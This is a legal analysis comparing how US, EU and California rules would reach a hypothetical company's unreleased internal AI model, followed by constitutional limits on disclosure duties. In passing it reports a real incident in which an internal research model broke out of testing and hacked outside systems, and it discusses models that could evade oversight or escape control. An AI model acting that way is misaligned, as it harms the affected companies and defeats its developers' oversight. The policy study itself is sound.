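This section returns to the hypothetical company with $5 billion in annual revenue that trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, never releases it, and uses it for nine months to double the pace of its own research. Here the company already sells older frontier models in the United States and Europe, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and has engineers in San Francisco and Dublin. In early January it decides that training will start on May 1. The run takes about 35 days on a cluster running at 10^20 operations a second. Staff test the model for the rest of June and use it in their own work from July 1 until the end of March.

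Nine months is long by past standards. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). The May 2026 version of this legal commentary cites METR's estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. But staff at the leading companies are now debating whether to keep some models internal permanently, so longer periods are likely.

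### January to April: planning the run

Under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, the January decision alone would have triggered a report. The company would have had to email the Bureau of Industry and Security on January 15, because the run was less than six months away, and again on April 15. If the bureau had sent its questions promptly, the answers would have been due in mid-February, more than two months before training began. The company could not have kept the run from the government, but the public would have learned nothing about it.

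That rule never took effect, and neither federal nor California law now requires such a notice. California's SB 53 defines frontier developers as those that have at least started training a frontier model, so it would not yet cover a newcomer planning its first big run. It covers the company in the example because of its older models, but the company doesn't have to disclose a plan, and its published safety framework would not reveal that a new model was coming.

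In Europe, the company's duty to disclose depends on whether the AI Act covers a model it will never sell. If it does, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. Those two weeks could start in January, when the company reserves the chips, and would start no later than May 2, when the run passes 10^25 operations, about 28 hours after it begins. If the Act doesn't cover the model, the company doesn't have to send the Commission anything.

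### May and June: training and testing

Suppose that in June the model takes over a well-defended simulated network in 14 of 20 attempts. No American law in force gives any official a right to be told the result. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework, so if the framework promises a hacking test before internal use, the company has to run one. But it can keep the result private, because the law requires companies to report incidents but not capabilities, and a successful test in a simulated network harms nobody.

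Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have told the bureau about the completed run in its July 15 notice. The bureau's questions had to cover red-teaming results, so officials could have seen the 14 out of 20 by mid-August.

If the EU Act applies, Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, and the Code requires it to send the AI Office an updated safety framework within four weeks of its notification. Pistillo points out that the Code's signatories have also promised to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The test results go in the Model Report, which would be due on July 1 if internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

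### July to March: nine months of internal use

SB 53 does more at this stage than at any earlier one. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. Managers who approve wide internal use on July 1 therefore have to follow the company's published process, but nobody outside the company sees their decision.

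Every three months, the company must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which makes three summaries over nine months. A truthful summary might report that staff had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, hack without supervision or evade control, and had rated each risk low. The statute doesn't require the summary to give the model's name, its training compute, its test scores or the number of staff using it.

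The transparency report never comes due because the company never releases the model. Even months of work on it by contractors wouldn't count as release if they were given access mainly for development or evaluation. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, six months into the example's nine months if it starts in 2026. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, notes that Illinois's law explicitly covers the development of models, but that disclosure still depends mainly on release. It expects the yearly audits to be the real check on internal work, but those don't begin until 2028.

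The company may stay silent in public, but it may not mislead people about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, released or not. If its chief executive told an interviewer that none of its models could do serious damage in a cyberattack, the June result would make that statement legally risky. Calling an older model "our best product" would probably be safe, because the claim is not about catastrophic risk.

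The 2024 rule would have been weaker in these months than its early warning suggests. The bureau's questions followed a notice of a large training run or a new computing cluster, and using a finished model would not have required a notice. In October and January, a company with no plans for either could have emailed the bureau to confirm that it had nothing to report. But a company whose research was going twice as fast would very probably have been planning another large run, which would have prompted new questions.

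### The doubled pace of research

No law in force requires this company to tell anyone the most important fact about it, which is that its research is going twice as fast.

Under SB 53, a faster pace of research is not an incident or, by itself, a catastrophic risk, but it can matter indirectly. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a company's development or use of "a frontier model" will contribute to mass harm in an incident involving "a frontier model". The wording doesn't require these to be the same model. If a company uses one model to build a successor and can foresee that the successor might escape its control, it arguably has to include that danger when it assesses the first model. But the company makes the assessment itself, and few lawyers would advise it to adopt this broader reading voluntarily.

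The other indirect route is through companies' own promises. Pistillo lists frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that all include thresholds for automated AI research. Google's threshold covers models that could make AI progress much faster than it has historically been, which closely matches the example. SB 53 makes such a promise binding, so a company that published this threshold has to test for it. But the law doesn't require companies to include the threshold, and a company could later delete it.

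The EU's Code requires more, if the Act covers the model. Signatories would have to evaluate the model for the ability to automate AI research, and describe in the Model Report how they use it to develop other models. A company could comply by writing that its engineers "make extensive use of the model for coding and experiments", which would be true whether research had sped up by 10% or by 100%.

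The 2024 rule, as published in the Federal Register, would have let officials ask for the number. Companies would have had to answer questions about any "ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" powerful models, and using one model to develop the next is such an activity. The list of topics was also open-ended, so the bureau could have asked even without that wording. But nothing in the rule required officials to ask, and the best time to ask would have been several months into internal use, when a notice might not have been due. The quarterly filing that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed would close this gap by requiring companies to report the figures without being asked.

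### The case that the EU Act doesn't apply

Whether European officials would learn about the model at all depends on a dispute over the AI Act's scope. The argument for leaving the model out has four steps:

1. The duties for general-purpose models bind providers that place such a model on the EU market.
2. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity.
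3. A company that keeps a model to itself supplies it to nobody.
4. The Act also leaves out the work that comes before the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach it, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service.

Huxiu's commentary reaches much the same conclusion by combining the definitions, and attributes the gap to legislators picturing a model as a finished product. Developers keep retraining existing models, and a model can do real damage while still in development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, likewise calls the Act "product legislation" in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Gori concludes only that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation,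 not that those models are exempt.

The third step is the weakest. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system to someone else for first use or "for own use in the Union", so the Act's drafters thought a company could supply something to itself. An opponent can reply that the definition of placing on the market leaves out "own use", which suggests that it requires another party.

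### The case that it does

Pistillo's best argument for covering internal models avoids this quarrel over "supply":

1. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
2. A model that has tools, access to the company's code and chips to run experiments on is part of an AI system.
3. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
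4. The company therefore placed its model on the market on July 1, when engineers in Dublin began to work with it.

The second step is hard to deny, because a bare model can only produce text, and nobody could double the pace of research with one without connecting it to other software. The third step relies on a recital, which explains a law but cannot override its articles. This is a limited problem, because the recital here helps interpret an unclear definition.

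The larger problem is that, under the recital's next sentence, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This exemption holds only if the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

The European Commission treats internal use outside this exemption as placing a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines give the example of a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's FAQ also extends the duties to such models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts whatever they keep in-house.

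### What counts as essential

A model that handles a company's holiday requests is clearly not essential to its products, but one that writes most of the code for its next commercial model very probably is. The company in the example is closer to the second case. It could argue, however, that its model is convenient rather than essential, because its engineers built good models before this one existed and could do so again, only more slowly.

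That reply gets weaker as the company depends more on the model. If the model has doubled the pace of research, the company would have made only half as much progress since July without it. Few businesses would call that merely convenient. But the Commission would have to know about the doubling to make this argument, and only the company knows. The law doesn't require the company to disclose the doubling, even though that information would help to show that the law applies. This is a version of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described.

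The Commission can partly get around this problem because the company sells other models in Europe. It can request information about those models, including how the company used AI to develop them, and the answer might reveal the unreleased model. It could not use this method with a company that sold nothing in Europe.

The company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve its production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers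 can study the behavior would be scientific. Using a model to make the training of the next commercial model more efficient would be product-oriented.

Size is a poor test of whether a project is scientific, as Pistillo concedes, since the Large Hadron Collider is huge and clearly for science. Purpose is a better test, and the company's purpose is to build products faster, so Article 2(6) probably doesn't exempt its model. A company that had built a model only to prove theorems would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

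Keeping the model out of Europe would be easier. If only the San Francisco staff used it, the company would have put nothing into service "in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, which might include research results sent to Dublin, but it mentions systems, not models. The Act's heaviest duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and assisting with research isn't one of them. The Commission would have to argue instead that the model was essential to products the company sells in Europe.

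In the example, engineers in Dublin use the model to build commercial products, so the Act probably applies from July 1. But the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts and the Court of Justice hasn't ruled, so a company could reasonably decide to file nothing and wait for a challenge.

### Duties from the start of training

The Commission takes a broader view of when the duties begin. It told Soares that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The guidelines contain the same idea, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

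This view is often set against the product reading, but the two are about different things. The lifecycle determines how early the duties begin for a model that the Act covers, not whether the Act covers an internal model at all, and Pistillo makes the same distinction. A company that plans to launch a model in October must already assess its risks during training in May, because starting on launch day would be too late to make the model safe, and both sides could accept this.

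The two readings give different results for a model that no customer will ever use. On the product reading, such a model is never placed on the market, so there is no date for the duties to reach back from. On the Commission's reading, combined with its treatment of internal processes, the model is placed on the market when internal use starts on July 1, and the duties reach back to May 1. The company would then have had to notify the Commission by mid-May, when it could still argue that it had not decided how its staff would use the model.

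The Commission's power to test models is ambiguous in the same way. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials can evaluate models before release. That is useful for models headed to market, but it doesn't settle whether officials can evaluate one that stays internal.

### A model that breaks out of its test

The Hugging Face hack shows how much the interpretation matters. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Andrš, found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

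On the product reading, the Act did not apply to that model because it was in testing, which Article 2(8) excludes, and had not reached the market. Constantin reported that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as an open question in the Commission's investigation. The result is uncomfortable because the Act would have applied if a released model had carried out the same hack.

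Article 2(8) has one exception, for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this testing as a deliberate, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, so the exception doesn't cover an accident in which a model attacks a real company's servers, even though the attack happens outside the laboratory.

Under the Commission's view, the hack could be reportable if OpenAI had released the model later, because the duties would cover the model's whole lifecycle. Oddly, whether OpenAI had to report an attack in July could then depend on whether it launched the model in October, long after the Code's five-day deadline for serious breaches had passed. The Commission could avoid this by asking whether the company intended to release the model, but a company would still not have to report an attack involving a model it intended to keep internal.

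Under Pistillo's reading of recital 97, the Act could apply to a model from its first day of internal use. It could therefore cover OpenAI's research model if staff were already using it for ordinary work when it broke out, but Article 2(8) would exclude the test if they were still testing the model before letting anyone use it. A new model is most likely to surprise its developers during its first tests, so this reading leaves out some of the riskiest weeks.

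*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office, but this doesn't settle whether the law required it to, because a company can report an incident without accepting that it had to.

The Act's remedies also fit internal models badly. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office could "restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market", but a model that no customer has cannot be recalled. The Commission would instead have to use its power to demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk, which normally requires an evaluation first. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that such a measure might cut off a model's internet access until the company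 had fixed the safety problem. That would be sensible for a model still in testing, if the Act allows it.

### Releasing a weaker sibling

Suppose the company releases a weaker model to customers in September and keeps the strong one for itself. What it has to disclose depends on how it made the weaker one.

The company might take the model from the May run and give customers a version with less additional training. The Commission's guidelines treat anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes this as "never a new model". Releasing the weaker version therefore places the model on the market, and the strong version is part of that model. The Code requires the Model Report to describe the versions the company sells "and/or" uses, including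 differences in their risks. The AI Office would learn about the strong version by September, regardless of how the dispute over internal models is settled.

In California, the released version would be a frontier model even if it were not very capable, because the count of operations includes the original training run. The company would therefore have to publish a transparency report. But that report summarizes the risks of the model being released and need not mention that a stronger version exists. A reader could easily assume that the published results describe the company's most capable model.

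The company could avoid even this by training a separate small model, with 4 × 10^25 operations, for its customers. California would then require no transparency report. In Europe, the duties for systemic risk would apply to the small model, because it is above 10^25 operations, but it would be a separate model, so releasing it would not settle the dispute over the strong one. The Model Report would still have to outline which techniques the company planned to use on the small model over the next six months, including any use of other AI. If the company trained the small model on the strong one's output, a regulator might argue that the two were one model, but the lifecycle rule follows the pre-training run, so the company would have the better argument.

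This variant is the one most likely to occur, because a company has to earn money while it keeps its best model back.

### Staying just below the threshold

Now suppose the company trains the internal model with 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the American threshold. That is 70% less compute than it originally planned, though better training methods could make up part of the loss.

SB 53 would not treat the result as a frontier model. The company would still have its duties for older models, but the internal-use summary covers only frontier models, so the company could leave this one out. The statute encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with smaller models. In the findings, legislators accept that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

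A company trying to stay below the law's threshold would have to limit how much it trained its model. If it used 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, it could use only another 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before the law applied. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning would have to plan for this from the start. Running the model, even for nine months, would not count toward the threshold.

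SB 53 would still protect an employee responsible for safety who warned the attorney general about the smaller internal model, because its whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, not frontier models. This protection depends on the company's other models making it a frontier developer, so the employee would not have it if the company had never trained a model above the threshold.

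Under the 2024 rule, the run would not have triggered a notice, but acquiring the hardware might have. A company had to report acquiring a cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second. The bureau would then have sent questions, which could have included what the company meant to train. Because only the acquisition triggered a report, a company that already owned its chips would not have had to report them.

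Staying below 10^26 operations would not help the company in Europe, because the model would still be at nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25. To get under that threshold, the company would have to give up almost 97% of its planned compute. Even then, the Commission could designate the model if it learned of its abilities, though it would be unlikely to learn of them if nobody outside the company had used the model.

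### The laws compared

The table compares the three laws on the same questions. The 2024 rule never took effect, and the EU entries depend on how the dispute over unreleased models is resolved.

| | Proposed U.S. rule of 2024 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | U.S. companies and people with training runs above 10^26 operations or very large clusters | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue |
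| What does it ask for? | Notice of the run, then answers to the bureau's questions | Notice of the model, evaluations, safety framework, Model Report, incident reports | Safety framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incident reports |
| What triggers it? | A run or cluster planned within six months | Learning that a model will pass the threshold, market placement, an incident or a request | Release, the passing of three months, or an incident |
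| Who receives the answer? | The Commerce Department, in confidence | The AI Office, with some public summaries | The public and Cal OES |
| What is the sanction? | Up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| When would officials learn of the unreleased model? | January | Between January and May if the Act applies, otherwise only by asking | About the end of September, if the company has assessed it |
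| Does it reach research speed-up? | Yes, if officials ask | Partly: a capability test and a description, but no figures | Only through the company's own framework or a link to catastrophic risk |
| What if a weaker version of the same model goes on sale? | No change | The Model Report must describe the internal version too | The public report covers only the released version |
| What if training stops at 9 × 10^25 operations? | No notice of the run | No change | No duties for that model |

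## Secrecy, free speech and other legal limits

A company can go to court to challenge a law that requires it to disclose what its models can do. In the United States its main arguments come from the Constitution, which binds Congress as well as the states, so a federal law that displaced the state laws would face the same objections.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, which includes some freedom not to speak. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag. A developer can argue that a law requiring it to write and publish a safety framework also forces it to speak.

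The reply is that businesses have always had to state facts, on nutrition labels and tax returns for example, and that this is very different from making someone profess a belief. Courts handle the difference by examining some laws more closely than others. There are three levels:

- **Strict scrutiny.** The government needs a compelling interest and a law that fits it narrowly. Most laws fail.
- **Intermediate scrutiny.** This applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech about a transaction. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary.
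- **The *Zauderer* test.** A reasonable connection to the government's interest is enough, if the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial and does not burden the speaker unduly.

The lenient test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer's newspaper advertisement. Philip Zauderer had told women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this.

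In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court refused to apply the test to a California law that required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but it described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and the subject was controversial.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set another limit in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to take positions on politically charged questions in language the state chose.

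### A published safety framework

A safety framework mostly contains facts about a company's own conduct, such as which tests it runs and what result would make it delay a release. The closest precedent for requiring companies to disclose such facts is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon drug-pricing law under intermediate scrutiny. Oregon makes drug companies report the reasons for large price increases and publishes what they file, apart from trade secrets. The industry argued that explaining a price means giving an opinion, but the majority said the factors a company considered are a matter of historical fact. The thresholds an AI company has set for its models are facts in the same sense.

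A developer would do better to rely on *X Corp.*, because people disagree fiercely about whether AI could escape human control, and a company that thinks the idea absurd still has to describe how it approaches the risk. But SB 53 defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and financial damage, and a company can write that it considers the danger negligible and explain why, which is much less of a political statement than the definition of racism at issue in *X Corp.*

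A court would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the requirement to publish frameworks, and the law would probably survive. Preventing mass casualties is a substantial interest. California would also have to show that publication serves that interest, and could point to the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, which relied on the company's published framework.

California could have lowered the legal risk further by publishing the frameworks itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money reached charities. The Court said the state could instead publish the fundraisers' financial filings. If developers filed their frameworks with Cal OES and the agency put them online, the public could read the same text, and companies could no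 longer object to being made to address the public.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements is more open to legal challenge when applied to statements outside advertising. Governments can punish misleading advertising, but an executive who writes in a newspaper column that the company's models could never endanger humanity is also taking part in a political debate, where the First Amendment protects many false statements. A judge could limit the ban to commercial claims without striking it down.

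### A confidential report to an agency

The First Amendment can apply to a mandatory report even if the government keeps it confidential. A California law required online businesses to give the state confidential reports assessing how their services might harm children. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to this requirement because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and so act as the state's censors.

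Courts have been much more willing to uphold requirements to report plain facts. One federal appeals court upheld a tax form for reporting large cash payments, and another upheld a rule that investment managers report their holdings every quarter. The Ninth Circuit discussed both cases in its Oregon decision and said it would prefer to save strict scrutiny for reports that contain political or ideological statements. It didn't adopt that rule, because Oregon's law also survived under the stricter approach the drug industry argued for.

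SB 53's incident reports should be safe, or nearly so, under either approach to state reporting because they are short statements of fact, much like the accident reports that railroads and airlines file.

The quarterly summaries of internal use are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Under the industry's approach, every report that isn't commercial speech gets strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit classed Oregon's reports as commercial because they describe drugs that people can buy. A model used only inside the company isn't for sale, so a summary of its risks might not count as commercial speech. California could then find it harder to require reports on a company's most powerful unreleased model than on the products it sells.

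The summaries might survive even strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law, since a private report to a few officials is about the least intrusive way to learn of a danger inside a company. Unlike the law in *NetChoice*, they also don't require a company to judge anyone's speech, because they concern weapons, hacking and loss of control. But the state would still have to defend them under strict scrutiny. The quarterly filings on automated research that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed would face the same problem.

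### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first big test of these arguments against an AI law is a lawsuit over training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system offered to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline.

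On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising.

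The ruling favored California, but Bernal found "a distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would win under that test. He thought evidence might yet show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. It had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused his own proceedings. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California describes the summaries as ordinary product information. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The question is a fair one, since the law's list of topics is open-ended.

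The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting a relaxed test for laws that require companies to give accurate information about their products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that a broad win for xAI could reach far beyond training data and undermine SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the chance of this was "probably pretty low", but that it was worth mobilizing against because so much would be lost.

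Strict scrutiny would be bad for all of these laws, but not equally. SB 53 aims to prevent deaths, which is a much stronger reason to compel speech than AB 2013's main aim of informing consumers, but AB 2013 requires disclosure of simpler facts. Under intermediate scrutiny, SB 53 would survive but be easier to challenge, because the state would have to produce evidence that each duty does some good. The court could also avoid the larger question by holding only that xAI has not yet proved enough to block AB 2013.

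xAI also argues that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. Bernal replied that the twelve topics make "high-level summary" clear enough for now. SB 53 could face a similar complaint about "materially increased catastrophic risk", the phrase that decides whether a model's deception is reportable. Officials and outside experts have already struggled to apply it to the Hugging Face hack.

The Supreme Court may settle part of this through the Oregon case. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked it to review the Ninth Circuit's decision, objecting that a state could now justify a disclosure law simply by pointing to an imbalance of information. In June the Court asked the federal government whether it should take the case (Moreno, 2026). That advice comes from an administration that had claimed in an executive order that some state AI laws unconstitutionally compel disclosure.

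### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Many states treat trade secrets as property, and a secret loses its legal protection once its owner reveals it to people who have no duty to keep it. A law requiring public disclosure of a company's training methods could therefore destroy trade secrets worth billions of dollars.

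The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned data that pesticide makers had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell their products. The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
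| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The agency could disclose health, safety and environmental data | No |

The outcome depended mainly on whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy. An explicit promise created that expectation. A company that filed after 1978 could not expect secrecy, because it knew the terms and chose to file in return for permission to sell.

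In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the ingredients added to each brand and let the state publish the lists if that could reduce risks to health. The court held that the law was a taking of property, though its judges disagreed about the reasons. The lead opinion did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts was a benefit the state could give in exchange for the recipes. Federal officials were already collecting ingredient lists in confidence.

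Oregon also won its drug case on this point. Its law lets officials publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, and the Ninth Circuit held that drug makers could not expect absolute secrecy in such a heavily regulated industry. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed with the majority on the takings claim because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a similar exception. PhRMA has also put this question to the Supreme Court, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026).

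AI developers would have a better argument than drug makers here, because their industry has no long history of regulation. Their argument would be stronger still for models they use only internally. Monsanto gave up its secrets in exchange for a license to sell, but a developer that keeps its model to itself asks the government for nothing, so a law making that model's details public could not be defended as part of such an exchange.

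Confidential filing leaves the government little to compensate, because a secret keeps nearly all of its value when only a few officials know it and they have a legal duty to protect it. SB 53 exempts reports to the state from public records requests and lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls these provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of compensation claims.

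AB 2013 is more vulnerable because its summaries are public and it covers models released as far back as January 2022, before the law existed. Even so, xAI lost this argument in March because it had not identified the secrets at stake. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Judge Bernal faulted the company for "generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries so general that they gave away nothing valuable. xAI argued on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. That could be true of an unusual dataset, but xAI would have to describe the dataset to a judge, under seal if necessary.

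A successful takings claim wouldn't necessarily invalidate a law, because the government can take property if it pays for it. But few states would pay the market value of a frontier developer's secrets, so in practice most would stop publishing them.

### Searches and self-incrimination

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a demand for a company's files is in some ways a search. The Supreme Court set a low bar for such demands in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order. The demand was lawful if it satisfied three conditions:

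1. The agency had authority to make the inquiry.
2. The demand was not too indefinite.
3. The information was reasonably relevant.

The agency didn't need to suspect anyone of wrongdoing. It could ask merely because it wanted assurance that a company was obeying the law.

A request for the results of every hacking test on a frontier model in the past six months would pass easily. A request for "all documents about safety" might not, because it could cover most of a large developer's email. A survey under the Defense Production Act would meet the first condition as long as its questions served the Act's purposes.

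Officials generally need a warrant to enter and inspect a business without its consent, unless it belongs to one of a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing or mining. AI development isn't one of them. Companies must also usually have a chance to object to a neutral judge before they are penalized for refusing to hand over records. A law would need to provide for warrants if it let inspectors use an internal model on a company's premises without notice, but not if it only required written answers by a deadline.

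American companies can't refuse to answer on the ground that the answer would incriminate them, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers only individuals. An employee who keeps a company's records has to produce them even if they incriminate the employee. Engineers can still refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them personally, including when a committee of Congress questions them under oath.

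In the EU, companies have limited protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission had sent questions to a French chemical company while investigating a suspected cartel. The Court of Justice held that the company had to supply facts and documents, even if the Commission could use them against it. But the Commission could not compel answers that amounted to admitting the infringement, which the Commission had to prove.

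*Orkem* was a competition case, but the same principle very probably applies to the AI Act. The AI Office could ask OpenAI when its agents contacted the RubyGems registry and what they did there, and demand the logs. It probably couldn't demand that OpenAI explain why it broke its duty to report a serious incident. The distinction matters little when officials want to know about capabilities, since test scores and logs are facts.

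### What a thief or a rival could learn

Companies also object that a government office full of capability reports would be an attractive target. In 2016 hackers stole unpublished company filings from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders profited from them. In January 2024 hackers broke into another federal agency's system, which held chemical plants' security plans and records of their dangerous chemicals. The agency found no evidence that anything had been copied but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen the files.

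Section 705's criminal penalty for leaks and SB 53's need-to-know rule protect reports mostly against careless or disloyal officials, but neither stops a foreign intelligence service. The AI Act limits what officials may collect and keep, which at least reduces the amount of information a foreign service could steal.

The danger depends on what a report contains. A thief who learned that a model took over a simulated network in 14 of 20 attempts would know that the model was worth stealing, but not how to steal it. A description of how the company guards the model's weights would help a thief far more, as would transcripts from a weapons test, which could contain the instructions that the safeguards are supposed to block. The EU's Code of Practice requires sample transcripts, and the American rule proposed in 2024 would have covered the security of weights.

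Officials could read sensitive material at the company, as they can with classified papers, and file only their conclusions instead of keeping copies. The FRONTIER Act would let companies forbid their auditors to copy records or take notes, and regulators could adopt a milder version of that rule. But an official who keeps no copy can't easily compare this quarter's evidence with last quarter's, or notice that a company has changed its account.

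Leaks to rivals, which Charnock and colleagues warned of, are a different problem because a single number, such as the share of computing power used for automated research, may be enough to do damage. Government offices keep such secrets fairly routinely, but AI companies will want to hire people who read these reports, and SB 53 sets no waiting period before they can take such jobs.

### What redaction can remove

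Redaction is the usual compromise between publication and secrecy. It can also leave a public document with little in it.

Drug manufacturers in Oregon have often claimed that information they report to the state is a trade secret. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, an average of more than four per report. The Ninth Circuit noted PhRMA's count of over 10,500 claims by the end of 2023. Oregon officials could publish a claimed secret in the public interest but had never done so, and the state's lawyer conceded that PhRMA's lawsuit might have influenced them. Many of the claims may have been valid, but companies had little reason to make fewer when officials never overrode one.

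SB 53's redaction rules are weaker because no official reviews a developer's redactions. The developer must justify each one, which would embarrass a developer that blacked out half its framework. But a safety result can also be a trade secret, so a developer could say it had removed "evaluation details that would reveal proprietary methods" and satisfy most readers without telling them whether the model had passed.

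The ban on misleading statements gives some protection, because a company that published the tests its model passed and redacted the ones it failed would risk a lawsuit. But the attorney general would first have to obtain the unredacted text, and SB 53 does not expressly give officials a right to it.

In 1978 Congress opened health, safety and environmental data on pesticides to disclosure, even when a company called the data a trade secret, but kept manufacturing processes protected. A law on frontier models could do the same by listing facts that a company may never redact. For released models, these could include which dangers the company tested for, whether safeguards were on during testing, and whether the model crossed one of the company's own thresholds. Test methods, transcripts and security arrangements would stay private. Under *Monsanto*, developers that filed after such a law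 took effect would have little ground to claim a taking.

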